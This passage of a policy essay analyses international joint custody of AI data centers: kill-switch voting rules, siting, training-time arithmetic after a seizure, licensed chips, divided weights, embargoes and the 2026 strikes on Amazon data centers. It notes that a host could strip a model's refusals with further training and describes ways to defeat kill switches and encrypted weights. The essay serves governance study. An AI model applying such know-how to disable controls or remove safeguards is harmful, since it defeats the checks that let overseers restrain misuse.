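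The proposal does not specify how many founders must act together to use a switch, and that number affects their chance of disabling a host's chips. In the response game, a host gained 4 if other states accepted its seizure. Suppose it gets −2 if they disable the chips, because it is left with useless hardware and angry allies. If the chance that they succeed is s, the host's expected payoff is 4(1 − s) − 2s, or 4 − 6s. The switch deters the host if s is more than two-thirds.

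Suppose also that each of the eight other founders has a 30 per cent chance of using the switch after a real seizure, and a 2 per cent chance each year of using it by mistake. If they decide independently and the switch always works, the results are as follows.

| Founders needed | Chance of a shutdown after a real seizure | Chance of a mistaken shutdown in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One | 94% | 15% |
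| Two | 74% | 1% |
| Three | 45% | Less than 0.1% |

With these numbers, a rule of two deters the seizure and keeps mistakes rare, but a rule of three does not deter it. Real governments, however, would not decide independently. They would consult one another, and if Washington threatened all eight at once, they might all hesitate for the same reason.

A rule of one, which lets any founder disable any site, has another serious flaw. The United States could seize its own half of the project and disable the other half at the same moment. The others would presumably disable the American sites in return, and both sides would then try to get their chips running again. The United States would have the advantage, because it would have chosen the day and could have prepared its engineers. Under a rule of two, it would need another founder's help to disable the other half.

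### Half the compute in one country

Suppose the eight other founders split their half of the compute equally, so that each hosts 6.25 per cent, an eighth of the United States' share. If Germany seized its data centers, the other members would still hold 93.75 per cent, so it would gain very little. If the United States seized its own, the other eight could match it only by pooling all their compute. If three of them stayed out because they depended on American troops, the remaining five would have 31.25 per cent against the United States' 50.

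The siting would therefore protect the members well against eight of the nine possible seizures but poorly against the ninth, the one the proposal was designed to prevent. A host with half the compute could almost certainly gain an advantage by seizing it, so the siting would not create a strategic balance. The members would have to rely on the kill switches and divided weights to protect against that seizure.

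Compute outside the project makes the imbalance worse. The treaty would restrict how American companies used their own chips, but a government willing to seize an international data center would hardly respect a limit on training runs. Suppose the United States has 72 per cent of the compute outside the project and takes both that and its half of the project.

| Project's share of world compute | American share after a seizure, if it hosts half the project | American share, if it hosts one-ninth |
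|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68% | 60% |
| 50% | 61% | 42% |
| 100% | 50% | 11% |

Equal hosting helps a great deal if the project owns nearly all compute, but only a little if it owns a fifth. A project that aimed at strategic balance would therefore have to acquire most of the chips that American companies now own and move most of them out of the country. Forethought proposes neither step because it wants a plan that the United States might accept.

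### A few remote sites

Another proposal from 2026 would have member states create an organisation to concentrate most of the world's advanced AI compute in a few secure sites, rather than spread it out. The organisation would start with the largest existing data centres and merge them over time. It would have a strong executive, like the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, and would monitor how everyone used the systems it developed.

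Several safeguards would restrain the organisation and its hosts. A minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could disable the chips remotely. The sites might also have built-in means of destroying the equipment. As a last resort, a state with the necessary weapons could bomb the sites, which would be far from any city so that an attack would kill few people. As conditions became safer, countries would get some compute back for approved uses, under quotas based partly on population and need.

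The 30 per cent rule is a sensible answer to collusion, since a host would have to win over more than 70 per cent of the members to be safe from a shutdown. The last resort, an attack on the site, is less convincing. The largest existing data centers are mostly in the United States, so it would again be the main host at first, this time with most of the project instead of half. Few countries could attack a site there, and those that could would risk a nuclear war. The threat would be much more believable against a weak host, but it is hard to imagine an American president moving the country's best AI hardware to one.

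The proposal argues that refusing to cooperate is dangerous too, because a nuclear-armed state that expected a rival to gain permanent superiority through AI might attack the rival's data centers while it still could. This risk is a good reason to want some agreement but a weak reason to prefer a few sites to many, and a government that expected such attacks would have a strong motive to hide or disperse its chips.

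### Which arrangement gives better warning?

Concentration would make a seizure easier to recognise. All the members could keep staff at a handful of sites, and their expulsion would give the clear warning the consultants wanted. Since no state would have a comparable data center of its own, any found elsewhere would also be a violation. But by the time the others were warned of a seizure, the host would already have most of the world's advanced compute, and they would have no data centers to take over in response. They could only disable the site, attack it or accept the loss.

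Spreading the computing power across several countries creates more places to watch than a single site would, and a local quarrel over visas or electricity at one of them may seem minor. But a seizure would capture only part of the total, and the other hosts would still have their own equipment. If the project split one training run among the countries, engineers elsewhere would also notice at once when a site dropped out, though they might first suspect a fault.

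The 1946 plan depended on both a clear signal and other plants to fall back on. The closest equivalent for AI would be a few large sites of equal size in countries that distrust one another, including the United States and China, each with staff from all the members. None of these proposals quite describes such an arrangement, which would require Americans to help build up advanced compute in China. The US government has spent years using export controls to prevent that.

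### Monitoring chips without owning them

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, drafted an agreement without joint ownership (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP and required approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Governments and companies would keep their chips, but any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility.

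The low limit on unmonitored chips makes sense because 16 H100s, each running at full speed of about 10^15 operations a second, would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. To break the ban secretly, a state would have to assemble a much larger cluster, and having that cluster would be a violation however the state used it. The agreement thus keeps part of the consultants' danger signal without requiring international ownership of the chips.

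However, the old difficulties with inspection return inside the monitored facilities. A government would own chips that it could lawfully use to run existing AI systems, and inspectors would have to make sure that it was not training a new one. If it decided to break out of the agreement, it would not need to seize anything. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave other states little time to react. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world dismantled its AI chips and chip factories, but they chose to let people keep using today's AI.

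The proposed agreement relies on strong verification and on governments' willingness to enforce the rules. North Korea's takeover of Yongbyon is a reason to doubt that willingness. But the agreement would not increase anyone's access to compute, whereas a joint project would put large data centers in countries that may never have had them.

The ban on research into better AI methods is probably the hardest part of the agreement to enforce, but there is a good reason to include it. The paper cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a cluster a ninth of the size could do the same job after two years. A joint owner of compute would face the same trend and would have to take over smaller and smaller data centers each year to keep its monopoly from losing value.

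### Would the joint body have too much power?

An organisation that controlled the world's most capable AI could be more dangerous than any of its members. Its executives might use the AI to entrench themselves, or a group of member states might capture the organisation and exclude the rest. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider both clear risks and expect developing countries in particular to be wary.

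One reply is that the organisation would have no army. The Authority proposed in 1946 could not have delivered a bomb even if it had made one, and Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that an AI monopoly might also lack the physical means to dominate anyone. This argument is weaker for AI than it was for uranium, because a sufficiently capable system might be able to break into computer networks, manipulate officials or design weapons for a government willing to build them.

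Forethought relies on the members to restrain one another, because each country would fear being shut out of power by the others and so would insist on checks. It also argues that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so a majority of them is less likely to want this than one leader chosen at random. The draft treaty would let members forbid the AI from being loyal to any one country or person.

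These replies work better for people inside the founding countries than for everyone else. The nine founders have fewer than 800 million people, less than a tenth of the world's population. Forethought calls the membership unjust to most of humanity but defends it as perhaps the only feasible form of international control. The members would promise not to use AI to violate other countries' sovereignty, but those countries would have no kill switch to enforce the promise. If six founders agreed to break it, the divided weights would not stop them.

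The plan for a few remote sites goes further. The organisation could use its most advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and strengthening defences, and a large enough minority of states could impose a pause against its wishes. A pause would stop an abuse that the minority noticed in time. But it would also halt legitimate uses, and members would become more reluctant to impose one as their economies came to depend on the shared systems.

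Supporters can also argue that without a joint body, a few companies or one government may end up with the same power and fewer restraints. That comparison is fair and strengthens the case for joint control, but it does not show that a monopoly is safer than several competing developers under regulation. Forethought lists the concentration of power as one of its own main hesitations.

### Who would agree?

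The United States would have to give up the most. Forethought proposes offering it foreign researchers, a secure supply of chips and help with the cost of training AI, since a single training run might cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. It suggests that the other founders first form a coalition to strengthen their bargaining position. They could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, close their markets to American AI or sell to China instead. The Netherlands has the most leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

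According to the proposal, such threats would carry more weight if American leaders came to believe that AI may soon accelerate its own development. Other countries would then have more reason to take risks, and the United States might be willing to sacrifice more. But the same belief would make an American lead look far more valuable, and a president who thought the winner would dominate the world might well prefer to win. This is the decisive-lead case of the game in the previous section, in which a state chooses to seize no matter what it expects its rival to do.

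Americans also have practical reasons not to put half of the compute abroad. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) cites the attack and then describes other risks. Spies or insiders could steal model weights or sabotage a site. The host's courts and agencies could force a company to disclose data or change how it operates. The host could also use the data centers as leverage in a dispute, since they would be expensive and slow to replace. No agreement with the host could guarantee their physical safety.

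The legal risk matters most for custody, because a host could use its own laws to take control without soldiers. A court order to hand over data or admit local officials would look like ordinary law enforcement. A treaty could make the sites immune from local law, much as embassies are, so that any such order would breach the treaty. Brookings discusses American assets in other countries, but the same reasoning applies to foreign assets in the United States. Under Forethought's plan, eight governments would have half of their joint project under American law.

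Brookings concludes that the United States should decide which kinds of work can go to which countries and on what conditions, not that it should keep everything at home. President Trump had already announced agreements in May 2025 for large AI data centers in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The American objection to custody is therefore more about foreign control than about placing computing power abroad. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralized control and global governance of AI by international bodies.

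China has been friendlier to international institutions, but it has not offered to put its data centers under one. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, and China suggested Shanghai as the headquarters. The organisation was meant to coordinate rules and help poorer countries get access to the technology, but it would not have owned computing power.

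A fair custody plan might suit China, which is well behind. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as the American company Nvidia in 2026. But Beijing would not find the proposed plan fair. China would have to stop its most advanced training runs and accept a minority stake, with no kill switch and no part of the weights, while half the compute would be in the United States. The Soviet Union refused a similar transition in 1946. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

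Middle powers have the most to gain from joint ownership, since they cannot keep up alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that they pool their compute, researchers and data to build advanced AI together. The partnership would try to avoid data centers in non-member states or under foreign ownership, because a supplier could cut off its access. In the blueprint's count for October 2025, the United States had about 1,079,000 H100-equivalents of compute, China had 231,000, and the other six G7 countries had 79,000 between them, about 7 per cent of the American total. The count must cover only part of the world's chips, since Google alone had about 5 million, but it still indicates how far the six lag behind the United States.

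The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027, so the partnership could become a serious developer. It would still be far too small to match the United States if Washington had seized an international project. Its members might do better to use it as the coalition that Forethought wants them to form before negotiating with Washington.

In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) see AI infrastructure as a source of power and argue that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead. Washington is more likely to support such a coalition than international custody, because the coalition would strengthen the American side. For the same reason, it would do little to reassure China.

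Allies could therefore agree to joint ownership, especially if it saves money, as it did for Urenco. The United States and China seem very unlikely to agree to it unless something badly frightens both governments. The table compares the five designs that would limit who could develop advanced AI.

| Design | Owner of the compute | Location | Who could stop it | What a host could seize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
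| MAGIC (2023) | The consortium | One site in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore | The consortium | The only advanced AI facility in the world |
| International Monopoly (2024) | One international body | Somewhere vulnerable to attack | Major powers, by withholding a key or threatening a strike | Most or all of the body's compute, until another power attacked it |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft (2025) | States and companies, as now | Monitored facilities in many countries | The coalition, through sanctions and, if necessary, stronger measures | Nothing new; it could expel the inspectors and use the chips on its soil |
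| Intelsat for AGI (2026) | The organisation | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | Founders with access to the kill switches | In the United States, half of the project's chips and one part of the weights |
| A few remote sites (2026) | An international organisation would control it | A few sites far from cities, at first existing data centers | About 30 per cent of members by remote switch; strong states by force | A large part of the world's advanced compute, if the switches failed |

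## What would a state gain by seizing an AI data center, and how soon?

A host that seized an atomic plant would have needed months to produce enough fissile material for an arsenal, and the consultants of 1946 counted on those months as warning time. Seizing an AI data center would give a host working chips immediately, and perhaps a finished AI system too. How soon it could benefit depends mainly on whether it has to train its own system or can run one that somebody else has trained.

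### How long a training run takes

A training run requires a certain number of arithmetic operations, so its length follows from how fast the host's chips can do them:

Training time = operations required ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation)

One H100-equivalent can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Utilisation, the share of that speed that a run achieves in practice, is often around 40 per cent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

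Suppose an international project owns 2 million H100-equivalents and, as in Forethought's proposal, puts half of them in one country. Eight other hosts split the rest equally. This would be a modest project, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. At 40 per cent utilisation, the large host's million chips perform 4 × 10^20 operations a second. A run of 10^27 operations, the limit in Forethought's draft treaty, would take them about 29 days. Each small host, with 125,000 chips, would need about 230 days for the same run.

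The large host would finish a run about 200 days before any single small host, even if both began on the same day. With equal plants, a seizing state's lead would have lasted only as long as other states took to respond. The eight small hosts could match the large host by pooling their chips, but they would have to agree quickly and link data centers in eight countries. If they took a month to start, the large host would already have finished. The Security Council took more than three months to meet after North Korea expelled inspectors, long enough for the large host to complete three runs.

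A small host's training run would also be close to the longest worth attempting. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are inefficient, because a developer who started later could use better chips and methods.

### The largest data centers today

Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centers using satellite images, building permits and company documents. In late November 2026 the five largest were all in the United States, and the largest was Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's data is for SpaceXAI's Grok 4, a 2025 system, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Developers now publish little about their runs, so some have probably been larger. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth in training compute at fivefold a year, which suggests that the largest run one year after Grok 4 would use about 2.5 × 10^27 operations.

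The table applies the formula to both sizes of run, at 40 per cent utilisation. The figures for the Malaysian and Emirati sites are Epoch AI's forecasts for late 2026.

| Data center | Country | H100-equivalents | Run of 5 × 10^26 | Run of 2.5 × 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | United States | 1,475,000 | 10 days | 49 days |
| Stargate Abilene | United States | 1,019,000 | 14 days | 71 days |
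| New Carlisle | United States | 818,000 | 18 days | 88 days |
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | 490,000 | 30 days | 148 days |
| Stargate UAE | United Arab Emirates | 250,000 | 58 days | 289 days |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | China | 130,000 | 111 days | 556 days |

Companies own all of these sites, but the times would be the same if an international body owned them. The times also change quickly. Epoch AI expects the Emirati site to reach about 2 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028, which would cut its time from 58 days to about a week.

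A calculation in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) provides a rough check on the formula. Lee calculated that the largest data center at the time could complete more than 20 training runs the size of OpenAI's GPT-4 run in a month. For that site, which had 370,000 H100-equivalents, the formula gives about 18.

The times in the table are approximate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates a site's power to within a factor of 1.4 about 80 per cent of the time. If the chip count for Colossus 2 were wrong by that factor, its 10 days could be 7 or 14. Developers can also train with 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but runs about twice as fast on an H100, and this would roughly halve every time in the table. A large site usually serves several users at once, though, so a host would first have to stop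 their work.

### No conversion time

A seized data center needs no conversion, because its chips already do what training requires. The host still has to take control of the software that assigns work to the chips, keep the power and cooling running, and find engineers who can manage a large training run.

The earlier formula for bombs can be adapted to AI by replacing production with training and seized stock with a partly trained system. Developers save copies of a system during training so that they can resume after a fault. A host that seized one of these copies would have to run only the remaining training operations.

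| What the host finds on site | Operations left | Large host | Small host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 10^27 | 29 days | 230 days |
| A system halfway through training | 5 × 10^26 | 14 days | 116 days |
| A system 90 per cent trained | 10^26 | 3 days | 23 days |
| Finished model weights | None | Hours | Hours |

Finished weights matter most, because the same chips can run many copies of a system at once. A system writes in tokens, short pieces of text that are often parts of words. For each token, it performs about two operations for every weight it uses. Suppose it uses 10^12 weights per token and the chips reach 10 per cent of their top speed, since running a system tends to keep them less busy than training one. The large host's million chips could then produce 50 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies to write 50 tokens a second each, far faster than anyone types.

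A small host could run 125,000 copies, an eighth as many as the large host. If it had to train its own system, it would be 200 days behind, but with the weights it can start on the same day. Even a host with few chips could therefore be dangerous within hours.

Other hosts that had the weights could respond just as fast, so in one sense the strategic balance would work better than with uranium. But storing usable weights at every site would be like stationing finished bombs in every host state, which the consultants never proposed.

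The host's gain would depend on what the rules already allowed it to do. A member of a joint project could presumably use the AI for medicine or engineering without seizing anything. Seizing the data center would let the host also use the AI for forbidden purposes, such as breaking into other states' computer networks. If the developers had trained the system to refuse such work, a host with the weights could probably remove the refusals with a little further training.

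### Copied weights, moved chips and hidden work

A host might not need to seize the data center openly. A system with 10 trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 5 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second internet connection could transmit in little more than an hour. Copying leaves the original weights in place, so an inventory would not reveal it the way it can reveal missing plutonium. The host could copy the weights months before expelling anyone, or without ever doing so, and run them on its own chips. Any warning would then come as the misuse began or afterward.

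Chips are harder to take unnoticed, but a host could move them soon after a seizure, as Iraq moved its reactor fuel. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so 10,000 chips would weigh roughly 160 tonnes and fill about nine large trucks. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, estimates that satellites can reliably detect a site drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss a smaller one.

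Ten thousand chips would need almost eight years to complete a training run of 10^27 operations, but by the earlier arithmetic they could run 10,000 copies of a finished system. Hidden chips would therefore be much more useful to a host that also had the weights.

The host could also leave the chips in place and misuse some of them. With a tenth of its million chips, the large host could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 145 days. The extra electricity use might not stand out, since Epoch AI reports that large data centers typically average 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that inspectors could use power consumption to reliably tell training from other work if a state was trying to deceive them.

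Scher and Thiergart prefer a physical restriction, in which engineers would divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could still answer users' questions, because text contains little data, but it could not exchange data fast enough to join an efficient large training run. They think this would need only small changes to existing technology.

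The restriction would also give a data center something like a conversion time, because a host with a million chips would have to reconnect about 7,800 groups of them before it could train a large system. But a project that trained large systems itself would need fast connections at its training sites, so it could use the restriction only at sites that ran finished systems. The restriction also would not stop a host from running stolen weights.

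### Better algorithms

Better algorithms reduce the operations a run requires, by a factor of three a year at the rate given earlier. A run that takes 10^27 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^26 in two years. That would cut the large host's time from 29 days to about three, and the small host's from 230 days to about 26.

This is the right calculation if other states fear a fixed level of ability, such as enough to design a biological weapon. If they fear falling behind, the host has to match the best systems, which keep growing. After two more years of fivefold growth, a leading run would take 2.5 × 10^28 operations, and the large host would need about two years to complete it with the chips it had seized. A seized data center could thus become less useful for keeping up with other states even as it became more dangerous in absolute terms.

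Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as AI needs less compute, searches for hidden chips will stop working first, because small data centers look like ordinary buildings. They think governments could keep monitoring known sites and chip factories for longer. Hundreds of thousands to several million AI chips already have no known owner, so a host might have more compute than its declared sites suggest.

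### Kill switches

The chips provide little delay by themselves, so designers of joint projects have looked for ways to add some. Forethought's kill switches, the most direct of these, use a small secure processor on or beside each chip. When another member sends a stop command, the processor checks the command's digital signature and shuts the chip down. Koopmanschap and Barten found kill switches in four of the eight detailed proposals they compared.

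A host could defeat a simple kill switch by cutting the cables before the command arrived, and could also shield the building against radio signals. The other members would have to act while they still had a connection, perhaps within minutes of the first sign of trouble, and few governments could move that fast.

With more time, the host's engineers could attack the secure processor itself. Scher and Thiergart describe a design in which a sealed enclosure destroys the chip if it detects tampering. In 2024 they estimated that one version could be ready and tested in less than two years, then fitted to existing chips. But they warned that current chips might not withstand a well-resourced state, and that the great majority of the verification methods they surveyed needed years of research. A year later, Scher and colleagues still planned to begin with inspectors who had physical access to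 the chips while engineers developed tamper-resistant controls. A project that started now therefore could not safely rely on kill switches.

Misuse of the shutdown switch is a serious danger because it could damage the host's economy. A member could threaten a shutdown to win a trade dispute, and a hacker who stole the signing keys could stop every site at once. Tamper sensors would also destroy some chips by mistake. If they destroyed 1 per cent of a million chips each year, at $30,000 a chip, the loss would be $300 million.

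Koopmanschap and Barten propose cutting off a site's electricity as a last resort, which would avoid the problem of chip security. That works while inspectors or a cooperative operator control the site, but after a seizure the host would control the power supply. Members could perhaps supply a data center near a border from the neighbouring country's grid. The host would then need generators to run the chips, though it might already have installed some as emergency backup.

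### Chips that need renewed licences

A licensed chip stops by itself unless it receives a fresh authorisation, whereas a kill switch works only if a stop signal reaches the chip. A host therefore gains nothing by cutting the network cable. The licensing body signs a message permitting a certain number of days or operations. The chip checks the signature, counts down, and stops when the count reaches zero. Staff could deliver the licence on a memory stick, so the chip doesn't need to be online.

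The length of the licence limits how much computing a host can do with the chips after a seizure. If the large host seizes the site on the day of renewal, a 30-day licence lets it finish its entire 29-day run. With a 7-day licence, it can complete at most 2.4 × 10^26 operations, about a quarter of the run. If usable weights were on site, licences would have to last only hours, because a 7-day licence would let the host run a million copies of the model for a week.

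With short licences, a broken connection or a strike at the licensing office could cut off hospitals and banks that depend on the system. Members could also cause a shutdown just by refusing to sign, whereas a kill switch requires them to act. If the project required signatures from six of nine members, any four could stop the chips by withholding theirs.

Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include offline licensing. It is no more ready than the kill switch because it depends on the same secure hardware. A host might save up unused licences, tamper with the counter, replace the software that checks signatures, or threaten the people who sign licences. Many old chips also have no built-in security that a licensing system could use.

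### Weights divided among members

Encrypting the weights would address the shortest delay in the earlier table, the few hours a host would need to start a finished system. Engineers can divide the key among nine members so that any six can reconstruct it. One standard method encodes the key in a curve that any six of its points determine, and gives each member one point. Five members who pool their points learn nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a curve of the same kind that passes through those five points.

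The mathematics is well established, and a project could protect stored weights this way today. But chips have to work with decrypted weights, so the complete system must exist in usable form inside the host's territory whenever it is being trained or used there. A host that seized a running data center would try to read the weights from the chips' memory before anyone could turn the machines off.

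Nvidia's newer chips offer "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware. Scher and Thiergart thought it promising but possibly too weak against a state. Their doubt gained support in October 2025, when academic researchers showed that they could recover secret keys protecting this kind of system by recording traffic between memory and processors made by Intel and AMD, using equipment costing less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machines, which a host would have. Forethought proposes dividing the weights only "if technically feasible", and in 2026 this was not yet feasible for a system in daily use.

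Dividing the key also gives members a new way to harm one another, because four of the nine could make a stored system useless to the rest by withholding their parts. If a war or an accident destroyed four parts, nobody could recover the system unless the project had kept a spare key, which a host could try to steal.

The members could instead split the system's layers among chips in different countries, so that no host had a complete copy to seize. But the chips would have to exchange data across borders for every token, which would slow the system down, and a dispute with one host could stop it altogether.

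### The locks on American bombs in Europe

The United States has dealt with a version of this problem for more than sixty years. During the Cold War it stationed nuclear weapons in allied countries and assigned some to the allies' aircraft. American soldiers were supposed to keep custody until the president released the weapons. In 1960 members of Congress toured the bases and found allied aircraft on alert with American bombs already attached, in some cases with a single American sentry beside them.

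In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the American nuclear weapons in Europe. These locks, called permissive action links, keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code that the host country's forces do not have. The early ones were fairly simple combination locks. Later ones are inside the weapon, which makes them hard for an intruder to bypass, and they disable the weapon after several wrong codes. The American guards can also disable some weapons themselves.

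The locks on bombs work more like licences than kill switches, because a bomb stays unusable unless a message arrives. Locking a bomb is also easier than locking an AI system, because a bomb sits in storage and needs its code only once. A data center runs all day, so its licence would have to be renewed hundreds of times, and its model weights would have to be decrypted for ordinary use.

A lock on AI chips could protect better than a lock on a nuclear weapon in one way. A host that seized a locked bomb could eventually take it apart and use the fissile material in its own weapon, whereas a chip that has self-destructed leaves the host nothing comparable to reuse. But if the lock is a separate device attached to an ordinary chip, a host that removes it without triggering the self-destruction gets a working chip.

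The most awkward difference is that the main host would also supply the locks meant to restrain it. In Europe, the United States designed the locks that restrained its allies. In Forethought's project, the United States would be the main host, and American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips. The other members would need to examine the designs, watch the manufacture and perhaps build the secure processors themselves to be sure that the Americans had not kept a way around the locks.

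No host country is known to have tried to break the locks on the nuclear bombs. In July 2016, during an attempted coup, Turkish authorities cut off outside electricity to the İncirlik air base, where the United States was widely thought to keep several dozen bombs, and arrested the base's Turkish commander. The base ran on generators for about a week. Nobody tried to take the bombs, so the episode provides little evidence about how well the locks work, but it shows how easily a host can isolate a guarded site without attacking it.

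### Cutting off the supply of chips

Other states could respond to a seizure by refusing to sell the host more chips. Only a few companies matter for this. Koopmanschap and Barten name ASML; TSMC of Taiwan, which makes almost all advanced processors; and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which make the fast memory that AI chips need.

An embargo would have no effect in the first 29 days, because the seized chips would keep working. It would matter later, because compute loses its relative value much faster than plutonium does. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a host that seized the largest site and could not expand it would have half as much compute as the new largest site after seven months, and a quarter as much after fourteen. Its chips would also break down. When Meta trained a model on about 16,000 H100s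 in 2024, faults, mostly in the hardware, interrupted the run roughly every three hours.

This pressure would be strongest against a small host that makes no chips. It would be weaker against the United States, which has Micron, most of the leading chip designers and some of TSMC's factories, though it would still lack Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory. China, which already faces American export controls, builds some data centers with its own chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of one of them, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's. That is about 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough to repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in under five months at 40 per cent utilisation. An embargo can leave a large state well behind the leaders but still able to build systems that were at the frontier a year or two earlier.

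### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

A faster and much riskier response is to attack the site. Iran attacked Amazon's Gulf data centers with drones in March 2026. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes these as probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any conflict. Amazon said that drones had directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that one had landed near a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). An Iranian news agency said the Bahrain site was targeted deliberately because it supported the enemy's military and intelligence work.

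With only a few drones, the attacks damaged parts of the buildings and cut the power, and the water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Cloud companies divide a region into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the strikes disabled two of the three Emirati zones at once, so the usual backup plans failed. Banks, payment services and delivery apps stopped working across the region.

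At the end of April, Amazon still expected repairs to take several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*). In September it announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of the Emirati zones (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). By then the whole Bahrain region was effectively offline. Six months is much longer than any training time in the table for the large host. A host that completely lost a gigawatt site would need about two years to build another, by Epoch AI's estimate, and would also have to obtain the chips.

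An attacker may be able to disable a data center without hitting its computers. Kahn points out that data centers depend on cooling units, generators and gas turbines that stand in the open, and that their fences and cameras protect against intruders on the ground. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that destroying some of the chillers could take a site fully offline. Such an attack would kill fewer people than bombing the computer halls, and it would leave the chips intact. The international body could then recover them, but the host could also bring in new cooling equipment or truck the chips elsewhere.

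The strikes showed that conventional weapons can stop a data center for months. This supports one part of the case for deliberately vulnerable sites, which Emery-Xu and colleagues had suggested before the war. However, Amazon's sites were commercial buildings in countries that were not expecting to defend them. A government planning a seizure could first put air defences around its data centers, and a nuclear-armed host could deter most attackers. An attack based on a false alarm would also seriously harm people who had no part in the dispute by disrupting banks and payments.

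Bombing would be least effective at denying the host the model weights. Most of Amazon's customers were working again by September because they had restored backups or copied data to other regions. A host that had copied the weights before the attack could likewise restore them elsewhere.
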